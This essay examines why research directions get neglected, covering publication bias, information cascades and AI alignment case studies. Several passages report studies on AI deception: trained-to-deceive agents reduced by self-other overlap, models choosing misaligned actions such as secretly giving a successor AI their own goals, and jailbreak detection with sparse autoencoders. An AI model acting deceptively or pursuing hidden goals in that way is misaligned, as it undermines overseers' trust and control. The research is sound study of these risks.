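A researcher may have good reason to leave a neglected gene alone even when they know it is promising. Following up a candidate gene can take months or years, and *Improving Reproducibility and Candidate Selection in Transcriptomics Using Meta-analysis* warns that choosing the wrong one can be especially damaging to the researcher's career. Stoeger and colleagues found that junior scientists whose papers dealt with the least-studied fifth of genes were less likely to go on to lead a research group. The difference between the middle fifth and the most-studied fifth was small, so a moderately unusual topic seems to carry little penalty. The comparison is observational, and the scientists may also have differed in other ways, such as the strength of their laboratories.

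In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013; final version in the *American Sociological Review*, 2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans estimated whether the rewards of unusual work make up for its risks. They built a network from about 6.5 million abstracts in biomedicine and chemistry, linking two chemicals once a paper had mentioned both. A paper could repeat known links, add a new link between known chemicals, or introduce a new chemical. Of the links in papers from 1983 to 2008, 85.8% were repeats. That share hardly changed, even though the number of untried links for every known one grew from 22 to 188.

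New work earned more citations when researchers managed to publish it. Papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, papers with a new link 11.00, and papers with a new chemical 12.90. A project that fails to produce a paper gets no citations, so the expected reward is

expected citations = probability of publication × average citations if published

A new-link project matches a repeat project if it is at least 8.38/11.00, or 76%, as likely to be published. A new-chemical project must be at least 8.38/12.90, or 65%, as likely. If repeat projects led to a paper 80% of the time, new-link projects would have to do so 61% of the time and new-chemical projects 52%. Foster and colleagues think it unlikely that novel projects do this well. In *Pressure to 'publish or perish' may discourage innovative research, study suggests* (2015), Foster called innovative research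 "a gamble whose payoff, on average, does not justify the risk."

That conclusion depends on a failure rate that nobody measured, because the data contain only published papers. The missing data also helps explain why papers on little-studied genes tend to be cited more, even though studying those genes tends to hurt a researcher's career. Projects that never produced a paper affect a career but don't appear in the citation figures.

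Foster and colleagues also found that winners of 137 scientific prizes introduced new chemicals and new links more often than typical scientists. They suggest that the hope of exceptional recognition explains why some scientists take the risk. A neglected idea may therefore appeal more to someone with a secure job than to a student who needs a paper within a year. The researchers' proposed remedies include funding people instead of projects and judging them over longer periods. Special grants alone may not be enough, since Stoeger and colleagues found that even grants for exploratory research concentrated on the same popular genes.

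### Does alignment favour easy problems?

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, alignment researcher John Wentworth accuses the field of a similar bias. The post compares most alignment researchers to the drunk in the joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth believes these researchers choose problems because they are easy, not because solving them would make superintelligent AI safe.

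The main mechanism in Wentworth's account is selection. Two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence available to people is misleading. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate and produces small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep supporting him. If this happens to enough people, most of the field ends up working on problems like Bob's, even if nobody compares the value of the two kinds of problem.

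Wentworth adds that some newcomers never get as far as Alice. They see the hard part of a problem, don't know how to start, and turn to an easier version, then find a justification for doing so. He blames the way effective altruism groups recruit undergraduates, and recommends recruiting people with about the technical skill of a physics postdoc.

One commenter replied that ease is a legitimate reason to choose a problem if people also consider its relevance. Adding a simplifying assumption and solving an easier version first are standard ways to attack a hard problem. The commenter added that theorists disagree about which problems are hard, so anyone who refuses to switch problems may spend years on the wrong one. Several leading research programmes of 2018 have made little progress since. Progress on a hard problem can also look like work on an easier one. Another commenter pointed to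 neural networks, which some old-school researchers in language processing and computer vision dismissed as shallow pattern matching while others made them larger and far more capable.

Both sides could accept the story of Alice and Bob. Wentworth concedes that the selection process would operate even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. They disagree about the value of the work, and on that question the post assumes its main claim and refers readers to arguments elsewhere. The gene researchers could compare the attention each gene received with the genetic evidence about it. Nobody has run every alignment idea through a common test, so Wentworth has to rely on personal judgement of the ideas' value.

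A neglected problem may not have a neglected method for solving it. Alice's problem may be as important as Wentworth thinks, but she left because she had no promising way to attack it. A newcomer to that problem is worse off than a geneticist studying C1orf106, for which standard experiments were available but hadn't been done. If Wentworth is right, too few people work on the hard problems, but that doesn't mean workable solutions already exist.

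### AE Studio's search for neglected approaches

AE Studio, a software consulting company that had previously used its profits to enter research on brain-computer interfaces, set up a programme to look for overlooked alignment ideas. The team builds prototypes of unusual ideas and looks for those with a "negative alignment tax", meaning that they make a system both safer and more capable. The programme's entry in the 2025 review of the field, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, lists about 15 full-time staff and three papers.

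When AE Studio announced the programme, it supported the strategy with a calculation. If there are 100 neglected approaches and each has an independent 1% chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 1,000 approaches, it is over 99%.

The result depends almost entirely on the 1% chance assumed for each approach. If researchers have quietly found that 90 of the 100 approaches don't work, and the other ten each have a 1% chance, the total falls to about 10%. The approaches may also share a false assumption, in which case they would all fail. The 63% applies only to someone who tries all 100, which a team of 15 can't do quickly. In the discussion that followed the announcement, AE Studio's side agreed that some approaches are neglected for good reason.

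The company's choice of ideas also reflected what it already knew how to do. Of the ten approaches in the announcement, three involved brain-computer interfaces and two more drew on neuroscience. Choosing work that suits your skills is sensible and may lead to ideas that computer scientists would miss. But it resembles the way biologists chose genes, and isn't evidence that the ideas are promising.

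The programme's best-known technical idea is self-other overlap, which comes from research on empathy. The hypothesis is that a deceptive agent represents itself and others more differently than an honest one does, so making the two representations more alike should reduce deception. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, compared a network's internal activity in matched situations, one concerning the agent itself and one concerning another agent. They defined overlap as

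overlap = −MSE(A_self, A_other)

where A_self and A_other are the two sets of internal activations and MSE is the average squared difference between them. An overlap of zero means that they are identical. Training then changes the network to increase the overlap.

In one experiment, Carauleanu and colleagues began with a simulated agent they had trained to deceive. They kept rewarding deception during the extra training, so any improvement had to come from the overlap. The extra training took 30 minutes, compared with 80 minutes for the original training. They report that the method reduced deceptive behaviour in several contexts, though its effectiveness varied by scenario, and they leave better generalisation to future work.

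These results make it less likely that the idea was quiet because it fails at the first attempt. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would work on a highly capable system. The researchers hoped that overlap would be a measure of honesty that is hard to fake, but training a network to score well on a measure can raise the score without changing the behaviour that people care about. A commenter on AE Studio's plans asked whether increasing overlap would necessarily improve a model's understanding of other people, which could make it better at manipulation. AE Studio was uncertain, but expected no significant gain in capability if language models and human brains work differently enough.

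### Alignment pretraining

A stronger example of a neglected idea that worked comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. That text includes a lot about AI, from films about murderous computers to research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. If a model learns from this text how an AI is expected to behave, stories about dangerous AI could help make the model dangerous. People call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

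In January 2026, Tice, Radmard and colleagues published *Alignment Pretraining*, which they describe as the first controlled study of the hypothesis. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most of the text about AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

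The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own goals. Some scenarios closely resembled those in the artificial documents. The researchers drew others from textbooks they had not used for the documents, to test whether the effect would generalise.

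| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios like the documents | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, far more than removing bad ones did. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on the textbook scenarios, which shows that the model had not simply memorised answers. After further training as an assistant, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was still 34% without the added examples and 9% with them. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

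The evidence that documents about badly behaved AI do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so rates of 45% and 51% may reflect random choice more than a tendency to misbehave. The documents made no difference on the textbook scenarios, and after the assistant training, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later.

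The positive result has limits too. The models were tested on choosing between two written answers, which is very different from acting as a capable agent over many steps. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training with different random starting points. Alignment pretraining also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, where bad behaviour in one narrow area spreads to others. The study shows that the idea deserves more work, but not that it would make a frontier model safe.

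The ideas behind the experiment had circulated for years. Tice and colleagues credit essays by the pseudonymous writer janus in 2022, Joe Carlsmith in 2024, and Alex Turner and the pseudonymous nostalgebraist in 2025. They take the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" from Turner's essay. Korbak and colleagues had built human preferences into pretraining in 2023, but did not test the effect of text about AI. A controlled test came at least three years after the first of these essays, but only about one year after Turner's.

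Cost explains part of the delay. Each full training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip, or $50,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. The researchers relied on donated computing and on free software that had recently made such work much easier. But a cheaper version worked almost as well. In it, they added the good documents in a short extra stage that used less than 1% as much text as the full run. The finished assistant made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. Someone with an existing open model could have tried this without paying for a full run.

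Habit may also be part of the explanation. Most alignment work on language models concentrates on the later stages of training, which makes sense if pretraining leaves a model's values more or less neutral. By 2025, other researchers had found evidence against that assumption. They had shown that models apply statements from their training text in new situations and tend to revert to behaviour learned in pretraining. These findings were evidence that alignment pretraining was promising, however many people were working on it. Many essays had discussed the idea but no controlled experiment had tested it, so how active the topic looked depended on whether one counted essays or experiments.

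## Failed attempts that are never published

Tice and colleagues describe their test of alignment pretraining as the first controlled study of the idea, but they could only know about studies that other people had made public. If a company had run the same experiment in 2023, seen no effect and never published the result, the idea would have looked just as untested. Researchers call finished but unpublished studies the file drawer. Measuring it requires a list of studies made before their results were known, and few fields have one.

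### Where negative results drop out

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, found such a list in the records of TESS, a US programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists. Researchers submit proposals, other researchers review them, and TESS pays for the experiments it accepts. It had accepted about 23% of proposals since 2010. Each study must be large enough to detect the effect its designers expect, so a small sample is unlikely to explain a null result, meaning one that does not support the hypothesis.

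The team analysed 221 studies from 2002 to 2012. They searched for papers on each one and, for more than 100 studies where they found none, emailed the researchers. They counted a result as strong if the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses, null if the tests supported few or none, and mixed otherwise.

| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written up but unpublished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
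| Strong | 91 | 4% | 34% | 62% |
| Mixed | 82 | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| Null | 48 | 65% | 15% | 21% |

Most null results never reached an editor. Authors who wrote up a null result published it 59% of the time (10 of 17), compared with 64% for strong results (56 of 87), and the difference is not statistically significant. Journals may still be biased against null results, because authors may have written up only the ones they thought an editor would take. Of 26 researchers who explained by email why they had not written a paper on their null result, 15 believed it had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting themselves. Nine had moved on to other projects. The remaining two had published papers supporting their original hypothesis, using smaller samples of people who were easier to recruit. Readers of those two papers would not know that a better test had failed.

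A search for publications would have found 21% of the null results. This is close to the figure in the earlier worked example, where a failure had a 20% chance of leaving a trace. Finding every unpublished manuscript as well would have raised the share to 35%. Franco and colleagues think the loss is unlikely to be smaller in the rest of social science, because people who have put in the work to win a grant have more reason than most to publish. An alignment researcher who spends a weekend on an experiment has put in much less work, though a forum post also takes much less work than a journal article.

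### Why researchers keep null results to themselves

*The state of null results* (Emery, O'Donnell and Dhand, 2025) reports a survey of 11,069 researchers in 166 countries for the publisher Springer Nature. Of those surveyed, 53% had worked on at least one project with mostly or only null results. Within that group, 68% had shared such results in some way or tried to, 30% had submitted a paper based on them to a journal, and 25% had never tried to share them. These last three percentages are best treated as approximate, because they are based on 7,057 people, while 53% of the sample would be about 5,900.

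About a third had told colleagues by email or in conversation, and about a third had presented the results at a conference. Only 6% had posted a preprint, a paper put online before peer review. A failure can therefore be common knowledge among people who talk to each other but invisible to a newcomer searching online.

In the survey, 1,489 people who had null results and thought it important to share them were asked why they had not tried. Of these, 69% expected journals to reject the paper and 52% did not know which journal to send it to. Fewer thought it would take too long (20%), feared for their careers (13%) or said that their institution or funder did not allow it (9%).

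Researchers who expect journals to reject their null results may be too pessimistic. Of the 2,119 people who had submitted a paper based on null results, 58% said a journal had accepted their most recent one. But researchers probably submit the null results they think have the best chance, and acceptance can take several attempts. A medical researcher in Denmark described trying 11 more journals over two years after the first rejection, and having to make the paper sound less negative before one would accept it.

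Those accepted papers came from about 17% of the researchers with null results. The share of null results that reach a journal could well be lower, because a researcher with ten null results and one accepted paper still counts towards the 17%. The sample probably also leans towards people who share null results, since the respondents came from Springer Nature's own audience and chose to answer a survey on this subject. Almost half worked in medicine or biology, and engineers and materials scientists were less willing to share than average.

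Even a published failure can be hard to find. An American physicist told Emery and colleagues about a null result that three journals rejected before a fourth accepted it. The physicist's colleagues never noticed the paper, and they still describe the idea it disproved as "plausible but untested". By contrast, people did notice when an American materials scientist published data showing that one approach to removing sulphur from coal was being pursued only because of false positives. Work on the approach more or less stopped as a result, which left few people to cite the paper. A newcomer who later came across the approach would find a quiet direction and a paper with few citations, and could easily take both as signs of neglect.

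### Machine learning's missing failures

The available measurements for machine learning come from published papers, so they can show suspiciously many successes but not how many failures went unpublished. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every paper that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and that compared its speed with a standard numerical method's. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 reported that machine learning did better, four that it did worse, and two that the results were similar or varied.

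Machine learning might really beat standard methods 93% of the time, so McGreivy and Hakim checked how each of the 76 papers had made its comparison. A standard solver can run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate, so a fair test compares the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. It must also use an efficient standard method, since some are orders of magnitude slower than others. At least 60 of the 76 papers (79%) broke one or both of these rules. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the results with stronger standard methods, which beat machine learning in seven. They mostly chose highly cited papers, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole literature.

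Some of the missing negative results had therefore been published, but as successes. The review also excluded one of the most popular methods, physics-informed neural networks, because researchers already knew that standard solvers beat it at this task. A method can have many papers and a run of positive results without working, so the same caution applies to the two or three encouraging papers that a quiet direction may have.

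Machine learning researchers know that too few negative results are published. *Position*, a 2024 paper that urges the field to embrace negative results, points to a workshop that collects unexpected failures, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Computer vision had a workshop on negative results as early as 2017. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) attributes the shortage both to authors' reluctance to report negative results and to journals' preference for positive ones. It notes that the two causes are hard to separate, because authors may be responding to what journals want.

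### What a failed experiment shows

Many failures would be hard to interpret even if all of them were public. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* divides failures into three types. In the first, the method was flawed, for instance because the sample was too small. In the second, a sound experiment found that the expected effect was absent. In the third, nobody can tell which of these happened. If a computational experiment did not converge, meaning that training never settled on a solution, the cause may be a choice the programmer made, and the result may show nothing about the idea.

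Machine learning produces many ambiguous failures, for at least three reasons. First, a training method has settings, such as how far the model's parameters move at each step, and a method that fails with one set of values may work with another. Researchers usually tune a method they believe in for longer than one they doubt. Second, training code with a bug often still runs and produces a mediocre model, which looks the same as the result of a mediocre idea. Third, results can depend on the model's size. A method that relies on a model's ability to criticise arguments could fail on a small model that can't follow them and succeed on a larger one.

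How strongly a failure counts against a method depends on who failed and how. For example, you might think a method has a 50% chance of being workable. If it is workable, a careful team would get it working 80% of the time and a careless team 10% of the time. If it isn't, every team fails. A careful team's failure should then lower your probability to 17%, but a careless team's only to 47%. If you have only heard that somebody tried and failed, and think the two kinds of team are equally likely, your probability should fall to about 35%.

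### What AI companies leave out

The TESS records included every study the programme had paid for, but outsiders see only what AI companies release. In its 2025 review, Arb Research listed 21 safety outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and 6 from Meta. These lists are selections, and they also miss some work published in other forms. The reviewers note that much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its system cards, the roughly 60-page documents it issues with new models, so a search limited to papers would miss it.

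Only one of Google DeepMind's 14 listed outputs mentions negative results in its title. That could mean the company's safety projects seldom fail or that it seldom reports the failures. Outsiders can't tell which, because the lists don't show how many projects the company started.

Companies have several reasons to keep a failed safety experiment private. A full account might reveal how they train their models, describe an unreleased model, or help people get around a safeguard. A company may also benefit from letting a rival repeat the mistake, as in the two-firm model described earlier. A team that has moved on may not want to spend a month writing up the failure. These are reasons to expect that some failures go unpublished, but they don't show how many.

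The failures that companies don't publish are probably among the most informative. Companies have the largest models and the staff who know best how to train them, so their failures are less likely to be due to carelessness or small scale. An outsider who collects only the failures of students and independent researchers may therefore have weaker evidence against an idea than the companies do.

### A programme that was private by design

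The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment non-profit in California, began a new research programme in 2017. The following year its executive director, Nate Soares, explained in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) that its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", so most would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called this the most extreme response it had seen to worries about openness in AI research.

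One reason Soares gave was that a better theory of how to build systems that can be aligned might also help people build more powerful ones, and it is hard to predict years ahead which ideas will do that. Another was that MIRI's researchers reported thinking more freely in private, where they did not have to ask whether each idea was safe to share. Soares also thought that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and that explaining them took time away from research. He also expected substantial drawbacks, because MIRI would find it harder to recruit, would get less feedback from other scientists, and would give donors less to judge it by.

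Outsiders did learn the programme's themes. MIRI wanted to replace gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that trains today's neural networks. It was looking for new foundations for optimisation, the search for good solutions, that would be transparent and possible to align from the start. It also looked for pieces of thinking that could be made fully transparent, and tested specific alignment problems in software. Soares mentioned that the team wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell, but withheld the technical details.

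Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the programme had "largely failed". Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether the problem was how MIRI had done the research, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI had lost hope partly because progress was too slow given how soon it expected highly capable AI, which would be a reason to stop even if the theory was sound. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and some staff stayed on to try to rescue it.

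The announcement disclosed more than most organisations would have. From it, anyone considering the same kind of work could learn that a dedicated group had spent about three years on it and been disappointed. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million across all its activities in 2020. But outsiders couldn't see what the team had built, which experiments it had run or where it had got stuck. They couldn't check whether the work was done well, and a new team could repeat the same mistakes without knowing it. In terms of the three types above, the failure was ambiguous even to those who had the details.

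The announcement also left room for misunderstanding about which work had failed. MIRI had continued its older and more public research on agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal reasoner embedded in the world would think and act. In a later forum discussion, a MIRI employee had to explain that the organisation was scaling back the 2017 programme, not agent foundations. Someone who confused the two would have taken the announcement as evidence against research MIRI was still pursuing.

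### Google DeepMind's results on sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders in March 2025, with enough detail for others to dispute them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity. It describes that activity as a few active features from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each feature will match a concept people recognise. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) asked whether these features were useful for a practical task. They reasoned that if the method was going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, it should already make something possible that was hard without it.

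They chose the task of recognising harmful user requests to a model. Some requests came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to trick the model into complying. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The model was the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

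The standard tool for such a job is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. The team expected the probe to do well on familiar examples but to pick up accidental patterns that would mislead it on new ones, and expected a detector limited to a few meaningful features to avoid this. But on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 1.0 on the training examples and 0.999 on the new ones. A detector using a single feature could not fit even the training examples. One with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new ones.

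Smith and colleagues checked whether they had given the method a fair chance. The original autoencoders had not learned from the model's own replies in conversations, so the team trained them further on such data, which closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity. If the reconstruction had kept everything important, these probes should have worked as well as probes trained on the original activity. They scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new examples, so the autoencoder was discarding some relevant information.

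The method did help in one way, by exposing flaws in the data. When the team checked which features separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones, it found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless data contained questions, so a detector could have used question marks to tell the two sets apart. The team corrected this and similar flaws before the main comparison. The corrections probably helped the linear probe too, and so made the autoencoders look slightly worse than they were.

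The team gave fundamental work on the method a lower priority, at least for a while, partly because of these results and partly because other groups had reported disappointing results on related tasks at about the same time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that the features sometimes did best on individual datasets, but that adding them to standard methods did not consistently improve the results. They also found that simple methods could find the accidental patterns too. The two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Kantamneni's group had posted more favourable results a few months earlier, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they described the new ones as "substantially more negative", so anyone who had read only the first post would have been misled.

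Because the details were public, readers could dispute what the failure meant. One commenter thought the test was unfair because the team had started with a human idea of harmful intent, while an autoencoder is supposed to find the concepts the model itself uses, which may be slightly different. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that he had never expected a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts, and still thought the features could suggest hypotheses about a model's behaviour. He agreed that people who had hoped for such a list should change their minds. The team listed several possible causes, some of which better training might fix, and said it was extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones.

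Other researchers kept working on sparse autoencoders. In February 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with random baselines and cited the Google DeepMind post. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cited that paper in May, as did *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) in July and *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), on repairing the reliability of one common type of autoencoder, in September. Much of this work addresses the questions that the Google DeepMind team had recommended, about the method's limits and how to measure them. The published failure therefore redirected some of the effort, whereas nobody outside MIRI could resume its 2017 programme from where it had stopped.

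The post might easily have gone unpublished, since Smith and colleagues presented it as a collection of findings they did not consider a good fit for a paper. In the comments, another researcher recalled finding in 2023 that linear probes were good at classification but mostly picked up accidental patterns. That result had appeared only as one figure in a long paper on another topic.

### Ways to recover more failures

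Some psychology and medicine journals now accept studies called Registered Reports based on their design, before anyone knows the results, and promise to publish whatever they find. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues, who found positive results in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, which could explain some of the gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that ordinary journals are missing many null results. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* proposed a similar process for machine learning, in which reviewers would not see the results, but conceded that a shortage of good reviewers would limit its use.

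Registration works best when researchers can settle the design in advance. Smith and colleagues retrained their autoencoders after disappointing early results, which made the test fairer. A registered plan would have had to allow for that retraining. Much alignment research is more exploratory than theirs.

Alignment researchers could register experiments in a public database before running them. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* gives the case for this and then argues against it. The database could prevent duplicated work, but a failure is close to worthless as evidence unless readers trust the people who ran the project, so somebody competent would have to review the entries. Companies would leave out their private work. Researchers would also leave out dangerous topics, and the gaps could show a newcomer where to look. The post concludes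 that the drawbacks probably outweigh the benefits, and instead recommends small grants for writing up negative results and public encouragement from well-known researchers.

The list of registered experiments may be more useful than that conclusion suggests. An entry with no result after two years would show that somebody had tried the idea, and a newcomer could write to them. A database that recorded only a title, a name and a date would need much less reviewing and would provide part of what the TESS records gave Franco and colleagues. It would still miss anyone who chose not to register.

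Individuals can also publish logs of their failures. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025) covers small projects in different parts of the field that its author tried during a sabbatical, and that did not work but "still have something to say". A log takes little effort and can record attempts too small for a paper. But this one leaves out the projects that its author thought uninformative, and a single beginner's failure is weak evidence against an idea.

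The founders of a new peer-reviewed journal for alignment research want to pay reviewers, publish quickly, and print each paper with the reviewers' summary of its contribution and caveats. These summaries could help readers judge how much a negative result shows. But the journal is starting with conceptual and theoretical work, and did not at first plan to accept replications of experiments. When a reader suggested accepting papers on the basis of their experimental design, one organiser considered it a low priority because they expected publication bias to be a smaller problem in foundational research. That may be right for theorems, but a theorist who spends a year failing to prove one also has little to publish.

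A new venue helps only if researchers write up their failed attempts. The 15 TESS researchers who expected rejection might have written a paper if a respected journal had accepted such papers, but the nine who had turned to other projects would have needed another reason to write one. Franco and colleagues suggest that funders could penalise researchers who do not write up the studies they were paid to run. In alignment, a funder could ask for a two-page account of each failed project, covering what the team tried, at what scale, how much tuning it did and why it stopped. This condition would apply to independent researchers and non-profits, but not to the companies, which pay for their own experiments.

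## Ideas a field rejects without saying so

Even complete accounts of failed projects cover only the ideas that somebody tried. Researchers also reject ideas without testing them, because they think the ideas are hopeless and assume their colleagues already know why. A field has a tacit consensus when most people in it share such a judgement and act on it, but nobody has argued for it in print. An outsider can't check reasons that nobody wrote down, but can ask how many people examined the idea for themselves and how often such people are right.

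### When agreement carries no information

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how a group can settle on the wrong choice even though everyone in it reasons correctly. In the paper's model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has private evidence about its value and can see what earlier people chose, but not the evidence they had.

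Suppose several researchers are each deciding whether to work on a direction that has a 50% chance of being workable. Each researcher's evidence is right 70% of the time, and each joins if the direction seems more likely than not to work.

1. The first researcher has only her own evidence. It is unfavourable, so she stays away.
2. The second researcher can infer her evidence from her choice. If his own is also unfavourable, he stays away. If it is favourable, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he stays away too.
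3. The third researcher knows that the first two would both stay away 59.5% of the time if the direction were unworkable and 19.5% of the time if it were workable, a likelihood ratio of 3.05. Favourable evidence of her own has a likelihood ratio of only 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, in the other direction. Even with such evidence she would put the chance that the direction is unworkable at 57%, so she stays away whatever her evidence says.
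4. The fourth researcher knows that the third would have stayed away in any case, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was and stays away, and so does everyone after him.

This is an information cascade. From the third onwards, researchers ignore their own evidence, so their choices give others no new information. The table shows how much more likely an unbroken run of refusals is if the direction is unworkable than if it is workable.

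| Researchers who stayed away | Likelihood ratio if each saw the earlier choices | Likelihood ratio if each decided alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 69 |
| 10 | 3.1 | about 4,800 |

If ten people refuse a direction in a cascade, where later refusals follow earlier ones, there is still a 25% chance that it would have worked, compared with almost no chance if the ten had decided independently.

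If each person's evidence is right with probability p, the chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong choice is

(1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

The chance that a cascade settles on the wrong answer is 37% when each person's evidence is 60% reliable, 25% when it is 70% reliable and 6% when it is 90% reliable. Adding more people doesn't reduce this chance. If 11 researchers with 70% reliable evidence shared it and followed the majority, they would be right 92% of the time, and a larger group would be right more often. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that none has started after ten people is below 0.1%, however weak the evidence.

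A cascade is easy to break because it rests on so few decisions. Suppose someone publishes a favourable result that is right 65% of the time, less reliable than any one researcher's private evidence. The odds against the direction fall from 3.05 to 1.64, and the next researcher with favourable evidence of her own will join. Choices then depend on private evidence again, so others can learn from them. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated what happens when 1,000 people decide in turn, each with evidence that is right 75% of the time. The group ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time if nobody publishes anything, and 98% if an average of ten results are published along the way.

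One possible real example is hybrid maize, which Iowa farmers adopted between 1928 and 1941, on average nine years after first hearing of it. Their long refusal may have been a cascade that ended when more evidence arrived, or they may have been sensibly waiting for that evidence. We can't tell which from the dates alone.

The order in which people decide also matters. If the best-informed person goes first, everyone else defers to them. When the first person's evidence is right 75% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time, the consensus is right 75% of the time, however many people join it, because it reflects only the first person's judgement.

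In laboratory tests, groups mostly behave as the model predicts, according to a review by Zollman (2025) in *Beliefs and Social Networks*. Individuals depart from it in two ways. Some follow their own evidence when they should copy others, which costs them money but helps the people after them. Others count choices made late in a cascade as extra support, not realising that those choices carry no information. An outsider who is impressed that "everyone" avoids a research direction could be making the second mistake.

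The model applies to alignment only where people see other people's choices but not their reasons. Alignment researchers publish many of their reasons in forum posts and comments, and these can correct a mistaken consensus. A tacit consensus has no published reasons that could correct it. A student may notice only that no supervisor offers projects on a topic, and a funder may know only that other funders turned an application down. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the similar example of a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper.

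Zollman also notes that the result depends on nobody ever receiving very strong evidence. If the next person's evidence always has some chance of outweighing everything the crowd has done, the group eventually reaches the right answer. In research, the strongest evidence usually comes from experiments, and a field that has abandoned an idea has stopped running experiments on it.

### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

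Philosophers of science often illustrate this danger with the history of stomach ulcers. *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, by Šešelja and Straßer, summarises the usual account before reassessing it. On that account, doctors spent decades investigating both stomach acid and bacteria as explanations, and had not settled on either by the early 1950s. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in the lining of their stomachs. Researchers dropped the bacterial explanation and concentrated on reducing acid.

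In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, a spiral bacterium that turned out to be the major cause of ulcers. An earlier large study by Palmer had missed it because his method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. On this account, every researcher who read Palmer's study had a good reason to give up looking for bacteria, and the field lost about 30 years as a result.

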